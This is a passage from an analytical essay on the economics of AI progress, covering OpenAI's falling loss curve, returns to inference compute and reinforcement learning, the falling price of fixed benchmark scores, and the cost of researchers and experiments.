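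This would have hidden progress in the flat stretch, but it could not have produced the fall, which came almost two years later. With 5 percent fewer tokens and no correction, the true decline before 2026 would have been about 0.036 a year, and the later decline would have been roughly four times as fast rather than seven times. Only a second tokenizer change, in 2026 and in the opposite direction, could make a fall appear where there was none.

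The choice of test data is a more serious problem. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen much faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 openly available reasoning models. He measured their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed whichever one he used. This makes it less likely that code is misleading in general, but he had no access to OpenAI's models or codebase.

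OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. A codebase has its own libraries, naming habits and repeated patterns, and a model that has seen similar code elsewhere can learn to predict these without getting much better at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole break is an artefact, and the size of the fall supports him. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing losses on several kinds of recent text, measured per character rather than per token.

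### What a plot against compute would settle

Pachocki's chart plots losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not released. A model that used 17 times the compute and one with a method 17 times as efficient would look the same on Pachocki's chart. If the horizontal axis showed compute instead, the first would lie further along the old line and the second directly below it.

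| Cause of the fall | New models on a plot against compute | What loss should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Further along the old line | Fall only as fast as compute grows |
| A backlog of research | Below the old line, after a single drop | Slow down when OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| AI-assisted research | Further below the old line with each model | Keep falling fast, including at other companies |
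| The choice of test code | Below the old line on OpenAI's code only | Fall more slowly on other text |

The slope of the line would also give the exponent for frontier models, and so the real returns to pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 is the most informative point. If it lies on the same line as GPT-4, its 3 percent gain was the normal return on a very large run. If it lies well above the line, the run went badly, as gw's account implies, and we can learn little from it about the returns to a run that goes well.

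With only one or two new models released, compute figures alone could not distinguish a backlog from AI-assisted research, because both put the new models below the old line. The figures would also need a careful definition, because Epoch AI points out that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used for the larger one.

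### What loss leaves out

Anthropic responded on 4 December 2026 with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote the response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan replies that this would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

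Kaplan's examples compare OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures oaoage lists from his post, along with Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index (AECI) | Epoch AI's index (ECI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
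| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

The two indexes differ by about two points at most, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic having supplied the scores. But they use similar methods and could share biases.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about ten points, so its expensive pretraining did produce a better model. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and beat it by more than 15 points, and o3 had almost the same loss and beat it by about 20. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose 29 points, from 126 with GPT-4 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and nearly all of that gain came without a lasting improvement in loss.

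Ivanov estimated how much progress happens at a constant loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from the loss of its base model and its release date:

ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years.

Models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average than earlier models with equally good base models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress came without any reduction in loss. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation, but its date term includes everything that improved over time except loss. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

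Pretraining may contribute more than the other half. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as the stage that lets it use that knowledge. If he is right, reinforcement learning may achieve more on a better base model, and that gain would not appear as a contribution from pretraining in either a table of losses or Ivanov's formula.

The 2026 models give an early indication of how much a lower loss improves capabilities. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro, while loss was nearly flat. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 14 points in less than nine months, or about 19 a year. By METR's estimate, loss was falling seven times as fast as before, but the index rose only about 30 percent faster. This may be partly because later training added less than in 2025, or because OpenAI has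 not yet had time to make full use of its better base models. The comparison also probably understates the gain, because GPT-5.2 Pro is a "Pro" version and GPT-6 Astra is a standard one.

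## What the last points cost in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly at almost constant loss. Over the same period, developers spent far more compute on reinforcement learning, and their models used far more to answer each question. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both have diminishing returns. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once per model, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

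### Why scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute

A model can use extra inference compute in series, by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or in parallel, by making several separate attempts from which some rule picks one answer. A longer chain lets the model break a problem into steps, check its work and recover from mistakes.

Parallel attempts are easier to analyse. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

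P(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

On a single task, raising the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent takes relatively little extra compute. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, it takes 32 attempts to reach 80 percent and 45 to reach 90 percent, or about 40 percent more compute.

A benchmark is different because its tasks vary in difficulty. The right-hand column of the next table describes a benchmark with five groups of tasks of equal size, for which q is 50, 5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 percent.

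| Attempts per task | Success on one task with q = 5% | Score on the mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group of tasks and adds 18 to 20 points. With n attempts, a model solves most tasks whose q is well above 1/n and few whose q is well below it. The score therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute as long as every tenfold range of q contains about the same number of tasks.

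Longer reasoning can produce the same kind of curve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tasks that take people longer also take AI agents more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this helps explain why scores rise smoothly, since each increase in the token budget lets agents complete more of the tasks.

The formula for parallel attempts fails when nobody can recognise the right answer. Software can test a program, but for many questions the best available rule is to take the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Attempts may also share a misunderstanding, in which case they aren't independent. When q is close to zero, extra attempts achieve little. If q is one in a million, it takes about 700,000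 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much feedback matters. They ran six frontier models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per run, at least ten times the usual budgets, and allowed up to 999 submissions. After each submission, the model learned either whether its answer was correct or, in a second version of the test, only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, and feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget among separate attempts worked best on plain question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where each action builds on earlier ones. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

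The scores with feedback overstate what most users would get, because someone who asks a model a hard question usually can't tell it which of its first 50 answers were wrong.

### From 75.7 to 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, tests of OpenAI's o3 directly measured how much it can cost to raise an already high score. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, ran a preview of o3 at two levels of compute on 100 unpublished tasks. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with prices it updated a year later.

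| Setting | Attempts per task | Tokens for 100 tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

About 172 times the compute nearly halved the error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. In log-odds, the gain was 0.81, the same as going from a score of 80 percent to 90. If log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, going from 80 to 90 percent would also take about 170 times the compute. It would take about 210 times if each doubling of compute removes a fixed share of the remaining errors, and about 80 times if each doubling adds a fixed number of points. Two scores aren't enough to tell which rule is right. On 400 public tasks, o3 went from 82.8 to 91.5 percent with about 86 times as many tokens, which again halved the errors.

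Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 failed about 9 percent of the public tasks, although people find them straightforward. Either its chance of solving them was close to zero, or it sometimes found the right answer but failed to select it. It's unclear from the scores which happened, because ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked.

The dollar figures are less certain than the multiple because this version of o3 never went on sale. ARC Prize first estimated that the test cost $20 per task at the low setting. In March 2025, it raised the estimate for the same test to $200 by switching to the prices of a more expensive model, o1-pro. Ord (2025) presumed that the estimate for the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000 in the same way. In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table.

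ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so even the low setting cost five times as much as a person. But the test also shows how much a new method can achieve compared with more compute. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier in 2024, and ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have reached o3's level with any amount of extra compute. By the time of the o3 test, a large ensemble of low-compute programs from a public competition could score 81 percent on another private set of ARC tasks.

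### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

Reinforcement learning made long reasoning useful, but its own returns are harder to measure. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, over about a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

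The second line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. A later OpenAI chart from o1 to o3 is consistent with this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased 10,000-fold.

If log-odds rise steadily at these slopes, going from 80 to 90 percent on AIME takes roughly 4 times the inference compute or 15 times the reinforcement learning. Both are far less than the 172-fold increase on ARC-AGI-1. Part of the difference is that o3 used its extra compute on ARC for separate attempts, which may use tokens less efficiently than a longer chain of reasoning.

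Ord is pessimistic because of how much compute reinforcement learning now takes. Scaling it up adds little to the total only while it uses far less compute than pretraining. Once it uses as much, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5-fold, and each further tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity between the two in July 2025. Ord also estimated that a gain as large as that from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling further would no longer be cheap.

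His earlier explanation, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), was that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. He writes that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, and on long agent tasks it may write a million. That result carries at most 1 bit, so the information per token is lower by a factor of tens of thousands to millions.

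The amount of information also depends on how predictable the result is. If a model succeeds with probability p, one result carries

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50 percent, 0.72 at 80 percent, 0.47 at 90 percent and 0.08 at 99 percent. A model that nearly always succeeds learns little from another success, so the last points on a set of training tasks are the hardest to get from those tasks. The developer can respond by switching to harder ones.

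Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall short of them by different amounts in pretraining and reinforcement learning. He adds that much of the text on the internet is of little use, while it almost always matters whether an answer was right, and that partial credit can provide more than 1 bit of information. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds less general ability than pretraining did.

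Results so far suggest that bits per token are a poor guide to returns. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If each unit of compute had improved the model thousands of times less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, the reinforcement learning could hardly have made a noticeable difference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers on their compute axes. It also argues that better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the slope since o1 and o3, when reinforcement learning used so little compute that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, so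 Ord's exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference compute is meaningless for those tasks.

Ord's forecast has not had a clean test, because companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do. In the year after he made it, the best models improved at least as fast as before, but larger pretraining runs, which he thought had stalled, contributed too. If Anthropic's recent acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, it was still producing gains well after Ord expected the easy ones to end.

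### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

The most detailed public measurements come from much smaller models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate. It followed an S-curve:

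R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second, and the ceiling was 64.5 percent.

Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed for any fraction f of the possible gain:

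C = C_mid · (f/(1 − f))^(1/B).

With B at 1.92, the reported value for the standard recipe, going from 80 to 90 percent of the possible gain requires multiplying compute by 1.5, and going from 90 to 99 percent requires multiplying it by a further 3.5. These multiples are small compared with those for pretraining. But the standard recipe's pass rate has a ceiling of 61 percent, and no amount of further training with the same setup would exceed it.

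| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 61.0% | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Longer reasoning in training | 64.5% | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| Larger batches (more problems per step) | 64.5% | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,200 | 16,000 |

Longer reasoning and larger batches raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but slowed training. A larger model raised it by 10 points and passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the small model used. The returns to reinforcement learning therefore depend on the base model.

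Some technical choices also moved the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the recipe by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. A different training objective also raised it by a large margin. The methods for averaging and normalising the learning signal mainly affected the speed, as did a scheduling change that kept chips from sitting idle. When they removed the improvements from the final recipe one at a time, the ceiling stayed within about 2 points, which is the normal variation between runs, so no single improvement was essential to reaching it.

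Easy problems teach the model little, because it learns nothing when all 16 attempts at a problem get the same result. If the model's success rate on a problem is 90 percent, all 16 attempts succeed 19 percent of the time. At a 99 percent success rate, this rises to 85 percent. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such cases out of the calculation and stopped training on problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time.

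A ceiling is hard to identify before a run gets close to it. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent. When they left out more of the early data, the prediction fell to 74 percent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears so late that most runs with limited compute never reach it, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the earlier part about as well as a curve that levels off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute, but were less reliable for programming and planning. A frontier developer can also keep adding new problems and larger base models, so the ceiling of one run is weak evidence of the company's limit.

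### What longer tasks cost

Even a successful attempt uses more tokens as tasks get longer. AISI identified the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity challenges. That minimum grew as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the minimum by about 1.6 to 2.

AISI illustrates the relation with thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token use rises faster in these examples than AISI's exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but in the examples it takes about a thousand times as many. The exponent is the better guide to how token use grows.

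Models need more than the minimum number of tokens to succeed on most tasks of a given length. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same reliability. That is seven times the task length for twenty times the tokens, or roughly three times the tokens for each doubling of length. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

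These runs can still be cheap. An unsigned online summary of what appears to be AISI's earlier cyber research, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, reports that runs with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. More ambitious tasks cost more, however. In one test from Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

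Until recently, agents would have wasted such budgets. According to AISI, many older agents soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors, but models since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens on cyber tasks. AISI also found that over the past year, the time horizon on its cyber tasks grew about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Evaluators who keep the old limit could therefore mistake its effect for a slowdown in progress.

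Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, proposes that early reasoning models benefited from longer reasoning only up to the lengths used in their training. A model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens would not benefit from extending them to a million. Some newer models seem to keep improving far beyond their training lengths. This would weaken Ord's argument, because a developer could train a model on short tasks, with frequent feedback, and still have it handle long ones. But outsiders rarely know the training lengths, and Tillman thinks the ability to improve beyond them may so far exist only in some fields.

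Differences in how well models use extra output might also explain why OpenAI's loss fell so sharply in 2026 while the general capability indexes showed no matching change. METR researchers proposed this in a note of 5 December 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models tested for the indexes can write at length before they answer, so a company can raise its scores by improving either the base model's predictions or how well the model uses extra output. The researchers think the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports. Researchers could test it by limiting every model to the same short output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have risen more sharply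 in 2026 than the general indexes did.

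## How fast the price of a given score falls

The first model to reach a high score is usually expensive to run, as o3 was on ARC-AGI-1, but later models often reach the same score for far less. The constant-score price measures this decline. It is the cost, recorded monthly, of running the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score.

### One curve falls while the other rises

A chart can plot the cost of answering one test question over time, with a separate line for each score. The line for 60 percent starts on the day a model first scores 60 and slopes down as cheaper models reach that score. The line for 70 percent starts later, usually at a higher cost, and also slopes down. The price of a given score falls steeply along its line, even though the starting points, which are the prices of successive records, climb.

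Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

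Some of the progress in scores came from spending more on each question. On GPQA Diamond, the models with the best score for their price improved by 1.30 log-odds a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was smaller on AIME, where holding the cost constant lowered the rate from 2.6 to 2.2.

The price per token can be a poor guide to either curve, because the cost of a task also depends on the number of tokens used. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra matched Anthropic's model at about 40 percent of the cost per task on a general index and about 60 percent on a programming index. The savings on the programming index came mainly from Astra using fewer tokens than any other agent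 tested on it.

### Thirteenfold a year

The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI based the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates the trend from 2023. Epoch AI extrapolated the figures for earlier years, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

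Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but Epoch AI elsewhere dates o3 to April 2025, so they may mean the smaller o3-mini. Luna was the cheapest of three models that OpenAI released together. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Luna scored 51 on the general index, compared with 59 for Sol, and cost about 80 percent less per task.

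At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. The actual fall in this example was about 15 times as large. One reason is that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye found that the price fell 66 percent a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, and 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

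The price of a score also moves in steps, because it falls only when a cheaper model reaches that score or a seller cuts a price. A comparison that ends just after a very cheap release will show an unusually large drop. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in the middle of the year. Prices fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). Developers work hard on mathematics and have little commercial reason to make chess puzzles cheaper to solve, which may explain part of the gap.

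The first drop in price can come quickly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI had released Astra about two months earlier. At the average rate, a drop of that size would take nine months.

### Why the estimates disagree

In November 2024, the venture capital firm a16z estimated that the price of a given score was falling tenfold a year. The price of a low score on MMLU had dropped 1,000-fold in three years, to 6 cents per million tokens, and the price of a much higher score had dropped 62-fold since March 2023. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that prices had fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Epoch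 AI warned that the fastest falls had all come in the previous year and might not last.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured the expected cost of one correct answer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's of March 2025. They count the tokens each model uses, and reasoning models use many. Their data start later and leave out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

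Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower fall, using an approach a statistics office might apply to computers. He estimated how list prices per token vary with a model's capability, then tracked the price of a given capability between January 2025 and July 2026. That price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
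|---|---|---|
| a16z, 2024 | Price per token, cheapest model at a fixed score | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues, 2025 | Expected cost of a correct answer | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of running the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, 2026 | Cost per question, cheapest model at a fixed score | 13-fold |
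| Zhu, 2026 | Typical list price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including many that a buyer looking for the lowest price wouldn't choose. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability level in his data also fell only 37 to 57 percent a year. Several models had already passed those levels when his data began, so the steepest part of the fall may have been over. A price per token also leaves out any saving from using fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but he had too little data on token use to show that it fell or to test Epoch AI's result.

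He also found that models already on the market became only about 7 percent cheaper a year. Half of the total fall in his index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. A customer who stays with the same model gets almost none of the saving. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Two models with the same score may not be equally capable, because the cheaper one may have memorised some of the answers. Zhu flagged six benchmarks that showed signs of memorisation. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one of his statistical methods it lowered the estimated fall in prices from 53 to 30 percent a year.

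### What makes a score cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues separated technical progress from market pressure by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and the price of a given score should mostly reflect technology. Chip costs fall about 30 percent a year, and dividing out that decline leaves the part of the price drop due to better algorithms. The table applies this method to their figures. Where prices fall faster across all models than across open ones, it treats the extra fall as a market effect.

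| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition and other market effects | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The split is rough. The 90 percent interval for the total on AIME runs from 5 to 26, and the market row would also include any technical advance that only the closed companies had. Some of the market effect may also come from companies selling at a loss, an objection that a reader, Nils Lehr, raised under Roodman and Bye's article. Competition can't push prices below cost for long, since such cuts last only until investors stop paying for them.

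"Better algorithms" here includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model needs fewer operations per token, so it costs less to run. The term also covers mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues could not measure these separately, but they suspect that both help explain why high scores get cheaper faster. The price of the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Erol and colleagues also credit new models with most of the savings. They found that common run-time techniques, such as majority voting, rarely improved results enough to justify their cost.

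### How long a premium lasts

If a score costs M times as much as a lower one today, and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the higher score will cost what the lower one costs now after

t = ln(M) / ln(r)

years. For the 512-fold step from 80 to 90 percent and a 13-fold yearly fall, that is 6.24 / 2.56, or about 2.4 years. For Lohn's 1,000-fold step, it is 2.7 years. At the fivefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, the two answers rise to 3.9 and 4.3 years.

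The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found changes the result less than one might expect, because prices fall faster than average at the start. If the quarterly fall shrinks evenly from 66 to 32 percent over two years and then stays at 32 percent, the 512-fold premium lasts about 2.5 years and the 1,000-fold premium about 2.9. Both periods start when a model first reaches the higher score. For a score that is already two years old, a further 512-fold fall would take about four years.

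Suppose a task costs $1 with a model that scores 80 percent and $512 with one that scores 90, and both prices fall 13-fold a year.

| Years from now | Price at 80% | Price at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $512 |
| 1 | 7.7 cents | $39 |
| 2 | 0.6 cents | $3 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 cents | about $1 |

The better model's price eventually falls to what the worse one used to cost, but the worse one's price has also fallen by then, so the better model is still 512 times as expensive. In practice the gap may narrow, because the price of high scores has fallen faster than the price of low ones.

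The calculation also mixes two kinds of cost, because the 13-fold rate applies to running a model and Lohn's 1,000-fold multiple applies to training one. The 512-fold multiple comes from the compute an image classifier uses for a single pass, which is closer to a running cost but is for a very different kind of AI.

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is still that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, while Patel and Han's tests on small models imply a gain of about 1.9-fold. If chips also get 30 percent cheaper each year, the threefold gain cuts the cost of a given training result by a factor of about 4.3 a year. At that rate, a 512-fold training premium would disappear in about 4.3 years and a 1,000-fold premium in about 4.7. With the 1.9-fold gain, both would take more than six years.

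Those gains have not reduced what the leading developers spend. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. *Our latest work*, also from Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Followers can build cheaper models partly because of the leader's spending. They can copy methods the leader had to discover and, if they have access to its model, train on its answers. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. The price of a follower's model doesn't include the cost of the leader's failed experiments or its first expensive training run. A buyer can avoid most of the premium by waiting two or three years, but only if some developer has already paid to reach the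 score.

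## What further gains cost in researchers and experiments

Besides the final training run, the first developer to reach a score pays for experiments, staff and training data, and it has to pay for them again to reach the next score.

### Where the money goes

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent (including pay in company stock), and energy 2 to 6 percent.

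Experiments now cost far more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that GPT-4.5's training run accounted for at most a tenth of that, even if the whole run took place that year. The rest went to other models and many experiments.

Some of those experiments require more and more compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among those that took a lot of compute, the amount needed doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible with only eight H100 chips.

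OpenAI's research compute has grown slightly faster than the compute each large experiment needs. The company spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, 80 percent more than in 2024. If chips became 30 percent cheaper over the year, that bought about 2.6 times as much compute. But each large experiment needed twice as much as before, so OpenAI could run only about 30 percent more of them.

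Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That total includes the cost of serving customers, so research accounts for only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating the two uses separately at five large developers.

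Training data is a smaller expense, but still a significant one. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and programs in which models practise tasks.

### What the pay offers show

Competition for researchers became unusually visible in 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new AI laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few people in senior roles had received such offers. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted an offer from Meta worth about $250 million over four years.

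Stock makes up much of the pay even for less famous employees. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Across roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to about $6 billion, or two thirds of what the company spent on research compute that year. This total includes employees who do no research.

A pay package of $250 million over four years can make sense for an employer because a good researcher affects how well the company uses its compute. The package costs about $63 million a year. If the company spends $9 billion a year on research compute, the hire pays off by making that compute about 0.7 percent more productive. A researcher who knows from a previous job which expensive experiments fail could plausibly save that much.

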